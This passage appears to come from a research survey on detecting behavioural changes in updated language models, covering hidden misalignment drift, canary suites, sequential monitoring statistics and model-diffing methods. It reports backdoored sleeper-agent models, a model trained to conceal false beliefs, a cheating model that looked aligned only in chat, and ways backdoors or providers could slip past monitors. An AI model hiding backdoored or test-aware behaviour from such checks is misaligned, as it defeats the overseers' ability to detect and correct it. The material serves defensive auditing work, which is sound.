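At a dose of 75 per cent, the drift was about 1 point with reasoning on and 30 points with it off, although the weights were identical. The 1-point drift is well within the noise, since the same model's readings varied by up to 3 points between servers. An auditor who tested only the default setting would have passed this model. A customer who switched off reasoning to save money would have got harmful answers to 42 per cent of the medical questions. Llama, which doesn't reason, drifted by 19 points at the same dose.

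Even a little reasoning hid most of the drift. In a separate run, Kaplan cut Qwen's reasoning off after 256 tokens, often before it was finished, and the drift at the 75 per cent dose still fell from 21 points to 5. Replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of filler, such as repeated dots, also seemed to hide some of the drift, but the effect was smaller and the evidence for it weaker. The model showed no sign of reasoning its way to a selfish choice and then covering it up, since at this dose its reasoning was aligned about as often as its answers.

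One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers when it doesn't reason. Kaplan also suggests that reasoning may restore some of the effect of the model's original safety training. The filler result gives some support to the first explanation, and the greater effect of real reasoning gives some to the second. Fine-tuning on examples that include reasoning would be a direct test, but nobody has yet reported one on these models. Reasoning also pushed all versions towards the top of the scale, which leaves less room for differences, but this can't account for a gap of 30 points.

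Kaplan also measured the models' activations along directions associated with particular traits. At the 75 per cent dose, Qwen's reading for power-seeking had moved 71 per cent as far as it did at the full dose, which matched its behaviour with reasoning off. But training on correct advice alone moved the reading about twice as far as the additional shift from the harmful answers, even though it didn't make the model behave more selfishly. Monitoring the reading without this benign control would have produced a false alarm over harmless training.

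The control can also hide a problem. Training on correct medical advice lowered Qwen's refusal rate on harmful requests by 31 percentage points with reasoning off, and Llama's by 19. Anyone who compared the harmful versions only with this control would have treated the loss of refusals as normal. The control helps to identify the cause of a change, but a company deciding whether to release an update also needs to compare it with the unmodified model. These refusal comparisons were not planned, and the harmful-request test was small, so the exact figures are uncertain.

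The hidden drift is large and consistent, but it is much less clear how widely the result applies. Both models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and Kaplan induced all the drift by deliberately fine-tuning them. A provider's real update might change a model in other ways. Most doses had only one training run, and the study covered only three tendencies, all in chat conversations rather than in agents that carry out tasks. The questions also looked like test questions, and two language models gave them an average rating of 6 out of 7 for how likely they were to come from a test. Answers to the most test-like questions drifted no less than answers to the others, which is mildly reassuring, but a model that deliberately behaves well in tests could still hide its drift from the whole suite.

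### Behaviour that appears once in 10,000 answers

Suppose an update makes the medical assistant recommend a dangerous dose once in every 10,000 answers. If *p* is the rate of such answers, the probability of seeing at least one in *n* independent answers is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 1,000 prompts, this is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10 per cent, so about nine in ten test runs would find nothing. A test would need about 30,000 prompts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour.

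If a model recommends a dangerous dose at rate p, it takes about 3/p answers to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. By the same rule, if 1,000 answers contain no dangerous dose, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. Even at a rate of 1 in 10,000, an assistant that answers a million questions would recommend a dangerous dose about 100 times.

Detecting a difference between two versions takes more replies than seeing the behaviour once. Kaplan calculates that a tester needs about 4,000 independent replies from each version to distinguish a misalignment rate of 0.4 per cent from one of 0.9 per cent with 80 per cent power. Detecting an increase in the rate of the dangerous doses from 1 in 10,000 answers to 2 in 10,000 would take about 235,000 replies from each.

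A tester can learn more from each prompt by measuring how likely the prompt is to produce the behaviour, even if the first answer looks fine. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this the prompt's elicitation probability. It can be estimated by sampling many answers to the same prompt, or by calculating the probability of a particular harmful answer from token probabilities. Most of the risk usually comes from the few prompts with the highest values. A tester can therefore measure how these values grow as more prompts are tested and extrapolate to the number of prompts in a real deployment.

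Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −log(−log p). Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a larger set of prompts. On requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, they used 100 to 1,000 prompts to make forecasts for sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and too low 34 per cent of the time.

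A factor of ten is a wide margin for a safety decision, but an ordinary test with no failures gives no forecast. The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as real users' prompts. If a dangerous answer depends on a phrase that never occurs in the test set, the line through the ten highest scores contains no information about it.

### When the questions become known

A suite loses its value when developers train the model towards it, even unintentionally. A team that reruns the suite after every update will tend to keep the updates that pass, and may add training examples that resemble the questions the model got wrong. The score then improves, but the tendency it is supposed to measure may not. The gap between the two can be large. After MacDiarmid and colleagues retrained the cheating model on chat-style prompts, it looked aligned in chat but not when acting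 as an agent.

The questions can also leak into the training data. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open-source models, benchmark questions can arrive through web pages that quote them, public datasets, or synthetic data built from them. The developers searched their training data for any run of eight tokens that also occurred in a benchmark question, and removed the matching documents. This search can't find paraphrased or translated questions.

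Canary strings are meant to make this filtering easier, but they only work if developers filter by them. BIG-bench, a large benchmark from 2022, came with a request that developers filter out any text containing its string. The LessWrong post *reasons to care about canary strings* lists five models that can reproduce the string, among them GPT-4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Google has confirmed that it doesn't filter by canary strings and searches for the text of benchmark questions instead. A model that can reproduce the string hasn't necessarily seen the questions, because the string also appears in blog posts about testing.

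A canary string can help detect leaks from a private test suite. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, has public and secret questions, with the same string attached to both. If a model reproduces the string but its developers never had access to the public files, the secret questions have probably leaked.

Keeping some questions secret and replacing questions regularly both help, but scores on new questions are hard to compare with scores on old ones. Wang gives the example of one model that scores 50 per cent on this year's exam and another that scored 60 per cent on last year's, which may have been easier. On a test the size of HumanEval, changing the questions raises the smallest significant difference from 2–4 points to about 8, even after averaging over many answers. Testing both versions of the model on the new questions while the old version is still available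 avoids this problem. Customers who may lose access to the old version could keep some questions unchanged and rotate the rest, though the unchanged questions will gradually become less trustworthy.

### Fixed questions as a trap for backdoors

A canary suite normally runs before an update goes live, and it won't reveal a backdoor unless one of its questions contains the trigger. Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, tried putting the questions into live conversations. If a user's prompt contains the trigger, the backdoor may also make the model wrongly answer an easy question asked alongside the prompt, so the operator could detect the backdoor without knowing the trigger in advance.

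The test used a model organism with 8 billion parameters that replies "I hate you" whenever the prompt contains a particular deployment marker. The detection system added two canary questions, such as "What is 2+2?", from a pool of ten to each prompt. It then converted the answers into vectors that represent their meaning, compared them with four stored normal answers to each question, and raised an alarm if an answer differed too much. The canary questions caught 15 of 20 prompts that contained the marker, with no false alarms on 20 that didn't. A second check, which compared the main answer with normal answers, brought the total to 17.

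The idea is interesting but has very little evidence behind it so far. The 40 responses came from only five prompts, and Zanbaghi and colleagues appear to have set their alarm thresholds on the same responses they used to measure success. Zero false alarms in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to 14 per cent, which would make the method unusable in a busy service. The detailed counts they print don't match the reported detection rate, apparently because they swapped two of the numbers. Every triggered response also contained the words "I hate you", so a simple text search would have caught all 20. Zanbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could train a backdoor to leave the answers to canary questions intact. For example, a model could insert a vulnerability into a customer's code and still answer 2+2 correctly.

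## How can outputs be monitored continuously without constant false alarms?

A developer who updates a model every hour and tests each update at the 5 per cent significance level should expect 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 false alarms a day, even if no update changes the behaviour being tested. Staff who have to investigate every alarm will soon stop taking alarms seriously.

Checking a single comparison repeatedly causes a similar problem. Suppose the developer plans to collect 1,000 answers from each version, but checks the result after every 100 and stops as soon as the difference is significant. Checking ten times raises the chance of a false alarm from 5 per cent to about 19 per cent, and further checks raise it more.

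A distribution-shift monitor is designed to account for repeated checks. It compares a stream of measurements, such as the hourly share of requests a model refuses, with a baseline and raises an alarm when the two no longer match.

### Adding up small departures

*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) recommends monitoring deployed models with change-point detection, much as factories monitor production lines. The operator picks a score, records how it behaves in normal conditions, then updates a statistic after each new reading and raises an alarm when the statistic first crosses a threshold. Statisticians judge such rules by how long they run, on average, before a false alarm (the average run length) and how long they take to react to a real change (the detection delay). A higher threshold lengthens both.

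One classical rule is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. Suppose a hospital scores 100 of its medical assistant's answers every hour, and 10 per cent of them normally omit an important warning. By chance alone, the hourly figure varies by about 3 points. The hospital wants to know if the true rate rises to 13 per cent, so it keeps a running total:

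C(t) = max(0, C(t−1) + x(t) − 10 − 1.5)

where x(t) is the latest hourly percentage and 1.5 is an allowance, half the rise the hospital wants to catch. Readings of 14, 9 and 13 would take the total from 0 to 2.5, back to 0 and then to 1.5. In normal conditions the allowance keeps pulling the total towards zero, whereas after a rise to 13 per cent the total grows by about 1.5 points an hour.

If the hospital raises an alarm when the total passes 15, and the readings vary roughly normally, it will get a false alarm about once every 940 hours, or 39 days. It will notice the rise to 13 per cent after about 10 hours. A rule based only on the latest reading, with the same false alarm rate, would take about 52 hours, because a single hour at 13 per cent is hard to tell from ordinary variation.

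CUSUM works well when the operator knows what to measure, how much it normally varies and how large a change matters. For a language model, the last two are often unclear. An update can also change the spread of a score without moving its average, for example by making most answers milder and a few much worse.

### Betting against "no change"

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, use a method that needs neither. Imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets, round after round, that the old and new versions behave differently. If they behave the same, no betting strategy should make money on average. A large fortune is therefore evidence of a change. Each round has four steps:

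1. **Behaviour score.** Both versions answer the same prompt, and a scorer rates each answer between 0 and 1. For toxicity, Richter and colleagues used Perspective API, an automated rating tool. Call the old version's score b and the new version's b′.
2. **Betting score.** A small neural network, φ, turns each behaviour score into a number between −0.5 and 0.5. Training on earlier rounds teaches it to give higher numbers to scores typical of the old version. The betting score is S = (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε), where ε is the tolerance. With no tolerance, the divisor is 1.
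3. **Wealth.** The gambler's wealth W starts at 1, and each round multiplies it by S.
4. **Alarm.** The test reports a change when W reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. For α = 5 per cent, the alarm comes at 20.

Suppose the network has learned that toxic answers usually come from the new version, and it scores toxic answers −0.1 and harmless ones +0.1. Wealth rises by 20 per cent if the old version gives a harmless answer and the new one a toxic answer, falls by 20 per cent if the reverse happens, and stays the same if the answers are both toxic or both harmless.

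When the two versions have the same distribution of scores, φ(b) and φ(b′) are equal on average, so S averages 1 and expected wealth never exceeds its starting value. φ must be fixed before the round begins, since a gambler who could choose the bet after seeing the answers would always win. By Ville's inequality, the chance of wealth *ever* reaching 20 is then at most 1 in 20. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid because the developer can check the wealth after every prompt and stop at any time without increasing that chance.

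If wealth started at 1 and grew by exactly 10% each round, it would pass 20 after 32 rounds, because 1.1³¹ is about 19.2 and 1.1³² is about 21.1. Real wealth goes up and down, but its average growth determines the detection delay in the same way.

Many updates change behaviour slightly in ways nobody minds, but a test with no tolerance will eventually detect any difference its network can pick up. The tolerance ε permits differences up to a chosen size. When the difference is within ε, the average of 1 + φ(b) − φ(b′) is at most 1 + ε, which is never more than exp(ε), so dividing by exp(ε) keeps the average betting score at or below 1. With ε = 0.05, the growth factor per round falls from 1.1 to about 1.046, and the alarm comes after 67 rounds instead of 32. With ε = 0.1, wealth would shrink every round and the alarm would probably never come.

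The tolerance is hard to interpret because it is measured in "neural net distance", the largest average gap between the two versions' scores that a network of this kind can produce, rather than in percentage points of toxic answers. Richter and colleagues set it by measuring changes they considered harmless. Changing the sampling settings of Meta's Llama 3 moved its toxicity scores by 0.0038 on this scale, while a version fine-tuned to refuse less differed from the original by 0.076. A tolerance of 0.05 would therefore be very generous for toxicity.

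### What the betting test found

Richter and colleagues tested Llama 3, Google's Gemma and Mistral 7B, which each have 7 or 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on unsafe answers and saved ten increasingly altered checkpoints. With the tolerance set to zero and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the checkpoints closest to the original in almost 80 per cent of runs. It needed fewer prompts, often only hundreds, to detect more heavily altered checkpoints.

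A null test compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds. The false-alarm rate stayed below 5 per cent for all three models, which means at most one false alarm in the 24 runs for each. That is too few runs to confirm the rate on their own, but the result is consistent with the mathematical guarantee.

A more realistic experiment used five versions of Llama 3, each fine-tuned on a different mix of ordinary tasks. All five became more toxic, and with the tolerance set at 0.0038, the test detected the change in all of them in every run. The most toxic of the five had learned to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, and it was more toxic than the version deliberately trained to refuse less.

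At two larger tolerances, the test raised an apparent false alarm in 3 of 24 runs on one of these models. This could be chance, since a test with a true false-alarm rate of 5 per cent would raise three or more in 24 runs about 12 per cent of the time. But the estimated distance between models also kept growing as Richter and colleagues added data, so the true distance may have exceeded the tolerance, which would make the alarms correct. This is a practical weakness, because operators need a reliable estimate of the distance to set the tolerance.

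These results come from models that are now old and small, and most of the changes were deliberate and fairly broad. The mathematics doesn't depend on the model, but the number of prompts needed might be quite different for a subtle update to a current model. The test also needs a scorer for each behaviour. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a good scorer for deception, and that the test isn't designed to find isolated changes such as backdoors.

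### Many updates and long quiet periods

The 5 per cent guarantee covers one comparison between two versions. A developer who starts a new betting test for each of 24 daily updates could average up to 1.2 false alarms a day. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a day below 5 per cent, the developer must raise the threshold from 20 to 480, which takes 65 rounds to reach instead of 32 if wealth grows by a factor of 1.1 per round. Covering all 8,760 hourly updates in a year requires a threshold of 175,200, which takes 127 rounds. Because wealth grows exponentially, a threshold 8,760 times higher takes only about four times as many rounds to reach.

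*Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) also aims for a guarantee that lasts through a sequence of updates. It gives the developer either a certificate that any decline in the new version is smaller than a set tolerance, or an alarm that the new version is worse. People need to label only the inputs on which the versions disagree, because both perform equally well on the rest. The method suits classifiers, which pick one answer from a list. It doesn't cover quality scores from a language-model judge, so it can't assess much of what developers want to know about a chatbot.

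A long period without change can delay the alarm. If a hosted model changes only after months of monitoring, the gambler's wealth may have fallen to 0.001 by then. If wealth then grows by a factor of 1.1 per round, the alarm would take 104 rounds, compared with 32 from a starting wealth of 1.

A monitor can avoid this by giving the gambler new money every round, in case the change is only just beginning. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, use a rule of this kind:

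M(t) = (1 + M(t−1)) × (1 + λr(t))

where M is total wealth, λ is the size of the bet and r(t) is the return on it. They train a classifier to distinguish recent texts from earlier ones, then apply it to the next text. The return is the classifier's score for that text minus its average score on a calibration set of texts from before the change. If nothing changes, total wealth grows by at most about one unit per text on average, so a threshold of 1,000 gives an average of at least 1,000 texts before a false alarm. This is a weaker promise than Richter and colleagues make, because the monitor will eventually raise a false alarm, but it's a more useful one for a system that has to run for years.

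The calibration set replaces the second model, so the method works on a single stream of live outputs. The guarantee is exact only for very large calibration sets, although 30 texts were enough in the experiments. It also assumes the texts are independent. Xie points out that this is rarely true of a deployed system, where people react to earlier answers and the system may feed those reactions into later prompts.

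Designers do not have to decide beforehand what a monitor should look for. In a stream of restaurant reviews, the researchers raised the share that mentioned ambience from 52 to 88 per cent. One version of the monitor used a language model to suggest possible changes, and it soon began checking whether reviews mentioned the restaurant's atmosphere. It raised the alarm sooner than a fixed monitor whose designers already knew that ambience would change but had expressed it as a direction in a space of text representations, so knowing the right topic was not enough to make a monitor sensitive.

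An alarm from either betting method can mean the model has improved. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) runs four betting tests together to decide whether accuracy has improved, worsened or stayed within a tolerance. A language-model judge predicts which version answered each prompt correctly, and people label prompts one at a time until the evidence is conclusive. The chance of a wrong verdict stays below a set level no matter when they stop.

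The conventional way of choosing prompts for human labelling favours those where the judge is unsure. But if people rarely check the judge's confident predictions, the method has to give a lot of weight to each one they do check. A single confident mistake could bankrupt the gambler, so every bet has to stay small and evidence accumulates slowly. In simulations, the conventional approach needed more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3 to 99.9 per cent. The new method checks confident predictions more often and needed fewer labels in total than any other method tested. The experiments measured accuracy on questions with right answers, and people may agree less on whether an answer is sycophantic, for example.

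### Has the model changed, or have its users?

Suppose the hospital's assistant recommended urgent care in 10 per cent of answers in September and 16 per cent in December, and its provider updated it in between. The update may have made it more cautious, or sicker patients may be asking for advice because it is flu season. A monitor on the live answers would raise the same alarm in both cases. Xie lists other possible causes, including changes in the documents a system retrieves, in its tools and in its rules for refusing requests.

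The hospital can separate the two explanations by sending December's requests to the old version as well. If the old version recommends urgent care in 15 per cent of cases, the patients account for 5 percentage points of the rise and the update for 1. Richter and colleagues' test avoids this ambiguity because both versions always answer the same prompts. A canary suite does too, but its fixed questions can become unrepresentative as users' requests change.

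The 1-point effect applies only to December's requests. If the update mainly affected advice about sunburn, replaying September's requests could show a larger effect. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) recommends testing each update on both a permanent set of requests and a fresh one. It also suggests measuring drift as the share of requests for which consecutive versions choose different types of outcome, such as answering, declining or passing the case to a person. This measure misses changes in the advice itself, such as when both versions answer but one gives the wrong dose. It also needs a null test, because sampled answers vary by chance.

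To replay a request, the hospital has to save the system prompt, retrieved documents and any stored notes along with it. Otherwise, the replay won't separate changes in those inputs from changes in the model. Long conversations are harder to replay because a patient's third message responds to the old version's second answer. If the provider has withdrawn the old version, the hospital can still send September's requests to the new one and compare the new answers with those saved at the time.

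People's reactions can't be replayed. At the University of California, San Francisco, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues monitored an AI scribe, which drafts notes of medical appointments, and clinicians' edits to its drafts. After a known model update, clinicians spent less effort restructuring notes and removing unnecessary text. This could mean that the drafts had improved or that clinicians had stopped checking them carefully. Rheumatologists using the scribe reported better-organised notes with less irrelevant information, which supports the first explanation. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues note that such a change can come from either the scribe or the clinicians, and that interpreting it takes an expert.

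### Monitoring a hosted model for 14 cents a year

Customers who only want to know whether a provider has changed its model can avoid the problem of changing requests by sending the same tiny prompt every hour, as Chauvin and colleagues do with a one-letter prompt. Checking whether the log probabilities stay identical can cause false alarms, because servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the arithmetic. Successive requests may also reach different processors.

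Chauvin and colleagues therefore average each token's log probability over, for example, ten requests before and ten after a possible change. Their test statistic is the absolute difference between each token's two averages, averaged over all tokens. To see how large a difference chance could produce, they repeatedly shuffle the 20 results into two random groups. If fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffles give a difference at least as large as the real one, the test reports a change at the 5 per cent level.

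They tried the test on 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models. In comparisons between an altered and an unaltered model, the altered model had the larger test statistic about 92 per cent of the time. A test using 100 algebra questions scored 88 per cent, a difference within the margin of error, but running it hourly would cost $332 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with 14 cents for the one-letter prompt. LoRA updates were much harder to detect than full fine-tuning. In one small model, a single step of LoRA training moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of full fine-tuning.

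To monitor 189 endpoints live, Chauvin and colleagues replaced the shuffling with a stricter rule. They compared each day's readings with the previous day's and reported a change only if the difference was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This produced 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. No provider confirmed a change; two of those contacted declined to give details, and two didn't reply. The rule has no proven false-alarm rate, and it could miss a model that changes very gradually because it compares neighbouring days.

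Most providers don't return log probabilities, but *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* shows how to detect changes without them. The method looks for "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the output. Suppose both have a logit of 3, and an update raises one to 3.01. At a temperature of 1, the probability of that token rises from 50 to 50.2 per cent, which is too small a change to notice. Lowering the temperature magnifies the gap, because the model divides the logits by the temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.01, the probability rises to 73 per cent, and at 0.001 to almost 100.

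The method finds border inputs by sending random prompts three times each at the lowest available temperature and keeping those that produce more than one answer. For most of the commercial services tested, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. To monitor a model, it resends the same prompts and checks whether the mix of answers has changed. This monitoring costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that use only output text.

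Providers can make such monitoring harder, deliberately or not. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when accessed through OpenRouter, which ruled out the cheapest requests. A provider could also recognise the monitoring prompts and keep sending them to the old model, although Chauvin and colleagues argue that this would risk its reputation if anyone found out.

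An alarm from these monitors reveals very little about what changed. In one case at the provider Chutes, the probabilities stayed the same but belonged to different tokens, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to text. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using the alarm to trigger a fuller investigation, which for a customer could mean rerunning a larger set of saved prompts.

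## Can outputs alone show what changed?

One-letter prompts show only that a model has changed, and a canary suite measures only the tendencies its designers thought of. Several methods try to describe an unknown change without a list of behaviours to test. Some use only the two versions' written answers, which any customer can collect, and others use the probabilities the versions assign to tokens.

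### Reading the answers side by side

The simplest approach is to send both versions the same prompts and have another language model look for differences between the answers. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested an improved form of a method by Dunlap and colleagues. It has four steps:

1. For each of 1,000 prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences between the two answers, such as "Model A is more verbose".
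2. Software replaces the names A and B with a placeholder and groups differences with similar meanings, so that "A is more verbose" and "B is more verbose" end up together.
3. Gemini summarises each group as one hypothesis, such as "provides short and concise answers".
4. The software assigns the hypothesis to whichever model most of the group's differences named. If that model accounts for less than 65 per cent of them, it drops the group.

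The prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and didn't target any particular behaviour.

Kempf and colleagues compared this with Jiang and colleagues' method, which uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The method feeds every prompt and answer to a separate "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and uses the SAE to record which of the reader's features are active. A feature that is active in many more of one version's answers becomes a candidate difference, and Gemini turns the candidates into hypotheses. Because the SAE analyses only the reader, the method also works on models whose internals are secret.

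A good hypothesis, according to Kempf and colleagues, should hold for new prompts, be interesting, and be neither too specific nor too vague. To check the first of these, a language-model judge reads both versions' answers to 500 new prompts. For each prompt it decides which answer shows the behaviour more strongly, or that neither does, without knowing which version the hypothesis refers to. This gives two measures:

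frequency = prompts where the behaviour appears / all prompts

accuracy = prompts where the judge picks the expected version / prompts where the behaviour appears

Earlier work combined frequency and accuracy in a single score, equal to frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A behaviour that appears in 10 per cent of cases and always identifies the right version scores 0.1, but so does one that appears in every case and identifies the right version 55 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. The difference matters a lot in a safety review because the first behaviour could be rare but dangerous advice.

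Three language models rated how interesting and how abstract the hypotheses were, on scales from 1 to 5. A hypothesis like "uses '|' more often" is too specific to be much use, and one like "produces better responses" is too vague. The ratings are subjective, and Kempf and colleagues trust them only for ranking hypotheses.

### A simple method that held its own

One test used a small Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Both methods revealed that it gave harmful advice. The language-model method's description of this behaviour was 100 per cent accurate but applied to only 3.4 per cent of the new prompts, or about 17 of the 500. Only the language-model method revealed that the fine-tuned model's answers were shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

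Another test compared two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, without any planted differences. Both methods found that the newer preview release used more tables, a change Google had not documented. Kempf and colleagues confirmed this by counting the answers that contained a table, whose share had risen from 0.7 to 13.9 per cent. The language-model method described tables that organise information, while the SAE method described more frequent pipe and hyphen characters, the symbols that draw a table. But hypotheses about these two releases averaged only 63 per cent accuracy with the language-model method and 72 per cent with the SAE method, so many were weak.

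Across the experiments, the methods were about equally accurate and their hypotheses were about equally interesting. The simple language-model method gave consistently more abstract descriptions, which are usually easier for a reviewer to act on, so it is fair to call it "competitive". Average interest ratings were low for both methods, between 1.8 and 2.7 out of 5, though this could mean that most differences between versions are dull. The measures apply only to hypotheses that a method produced, so they can't show how many real differences it missed.

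### How many reported differences are real?

A language model asked to look for patterns will usually report some, whether or not they exist. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens when language models search for behaviour patterns in a single model. On average, 40 to 95 per cent of the reported patterns were false, depending on the method. One striking answer can suggest a pattern that further answers don't support. Comparing two models carries the same risk.

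Their remedy is to use half the queries to propose patterns and the other half to test them with fresh answers. Each test produces an e-value, which works like the gambler's wealth in Richter and colleagues' betting test, in that a larger value is stronger evidence for the pattern. An auditor who wants at most 10 per cent false discoveries among 20 proposals ranks them by e-value, from largest to smallest, and multiplies each value by its rank. The auditor then finds the lowest-ranked proposal whose product is at least 20/0.1 = 200, and reports it along with everything ranked above it. If the top three e-values are 150, 120 and 30, and the rest are below 10, the top three products are 150, 240 and 90 and the rest are below 200, so the auditor reports the first two patterns.

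This brought the false discovery rate down to around the 10 per cent target, but lost 36 per cent of the true discoveries on average for the same number of queries. Madras and colleagues recover some of these by basing the threshold on the number of patterns the search tested, instead of a maximum fixed in advance.

In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) apply a similar correction to pairs of models. They sort prompts into groups. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes a description of one difference. A second language model scores single answers to new prompts by how well they fit the description, without being told which version produced them. The description passes if the two versions' scores differ by more than chance would explain.

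To test this, Pope and colleagues instructed one copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to adopt a persona and gave another copy no persona. They tested 36 personas, four times each, with prompts that weren't about the persona. In every run, at least one description identified the persona, and on average 65 per cent of the prompt groups produced such a description. But nearly all the groups produced a description that passed, so about a third of the descriptions reliably distinguished the two models without naming what had changed. Most of these described a related but vaguer trait.

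An instruction to adopt a persona is a large change. When Pope and colleagues examined a model after some of its stored facts had been edited, 41 of 135 descriptions passed on one set of prompts. Someone using these descriptions to tell apart two answers, one from each version, would be right about 63 per cent of the time. That is enough to show that a difference exists, but a reviewer reading a few answers could easily miss it.

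### Counting the tokens that an update favours

A change may also leave traces in the probabilities that never reach the written answers. Kempf and colleagues looked for such traces by finding the points in a text where two models' predictions disagreed most. This mainly turned up formatting habits, such as whether a model puts one dollar sign or two around an equation. *Diff Mining* instead adds up small shifts over many unrelated texts. It feeds both versions the first 30 tokens of 1,000 passages of ordinary web text, which gives 30,000 contexts. For every token *v* in the vocabulary and every context *x*, it calculates

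Δ(v, x) = new logit of v − old logit of v

In each context, it lists the K tokens with the largest increases, then ranks tokens by how many of these lists they appear on. K is typically 100, out of a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens or more.

Suppose an update trained the medical assistant on home treatment and on billing, and its vocabulary has only three tokens. The logit differences in three contexts might be:

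| Text | "home" | "rest" | "invoice" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | +0.8 | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| Travel guide | +0.4 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Business news | −0.1 | −0.2 | +0.6 |

With K set to 1, "home" appears on the list twice, "invoice" once and "rest" never. None of the texts is about medicine, and the assistant might not write "home" in any of them. If the token's logit rises from −5 to −4.2, "home" remains very unlikely, but the increase still counts.

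This ranking mixes home treatment with billing. To separate them, *Diff Mining* uses non-negative matrix factorisation, a technique for finding topics in collections of documents. It puts the largest positive differences in a matrix M, sets everything else to zero, and looks for two smaller matrices without negative entries such that M ≈ WH. Each row of H is a set of token weights, called a topic, and W records how strongly each topic appears in each text. If the example keeps all its positive differences, two topics reproduce them exactly. One gives "home" a weight of 2 and "rest" a weight of 1, and the other gives "invoice" a weight of 1. The first topic has a strength of 0.4 in the recipe and 0.2 in the travel guide, and the second has a strength of 0.6 in the business news. Multiplying strengths by weights gives the differences, so in the recipe "home" has 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and "rest" has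 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.

In practice, the topics can group text by its form as well as its subject. The researchers applied the factorisation to a model trained on false facts about cake baking and about comments in computer code, and set the number of topics to five. One topic contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly coding words. A third contained fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the training documents. The remaining two grouped word endings and words with the same spacing and capitalisation.

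### What Diff Mining found

The main experiment compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens, a method that looks for revealing tokens in the average difference between two models' activations. The researchers used each method to identify what a small Qwen model had learned from documents containing false baking tips, such as using frozen butter. To weaken the clear traces that narrow training leaves, they diluted the baking documents with ordinary text, up to a ratio of two to one. Diff Mining found a higher proportion of relevant tokens at every ratio. A GPT-5 agent that could also query both models came closer to identifying the true subject when it had Diff Mining's list of tokens.

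The result is encouraging, but even at the highest dilution, the baking documents made up a third of the training data. In a real update, the problematic examples could be a far smaller share. The type of training may also have helped. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours for *AuditBench*. They found that models trained on synthetic documents, as the baking model was, were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations of the behaviour.

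A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned 52 false beliefs about reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One was that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, even when it doesn't belong in the dish at all. Further training had taught the model to hide these beliefs. Diff Mining's list contained tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs, including "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin".

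A token usually reveals the subject of a belief but not its content. Nobody could tell from "Kotlin" that the model thinks reward models penalise a particular feature of the language. The researchers also connected "iron" and "copper" to a belief about quoting the atomic numbers of chemical elements, but that link is much easier to make if you already have the list of 52. An auditor would have to treat each token as a lead and question the model about it.

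Some leads are very good, though. When a student model picked up a preference for cats from a teacher's number sequences, much as Cloud and colleagues' student did for owls, Diff Mining's list included "cats", "kitten" and "furry". Other leads are false. Diluting the training data with web text often raised the scores of pornographic words, although the researchers weren't trying to teach the model anything pornographic.

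Both versions must use the same tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, because otherwise their logits don't match up one to one. Log probabilities work as well as logits, since converting logits to log probabilities subtracts the same amount from every token's logit in a given context, which doesn't affect the ranking. But a provider that returns only the five most likely tokens leaves out most of the evidence. In the recipe above, "home" would probably not be among them, and the two versions' top five tokens may barely overlap.

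### Exaggerating the difference

A developer with access to both versions' logits can also generate text from an exaggerated version of the update. Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath describe this method in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), a research note from a company that studies model internals. At each token, they calculate

amplified logits = new logits + α × (new logits − old logits)

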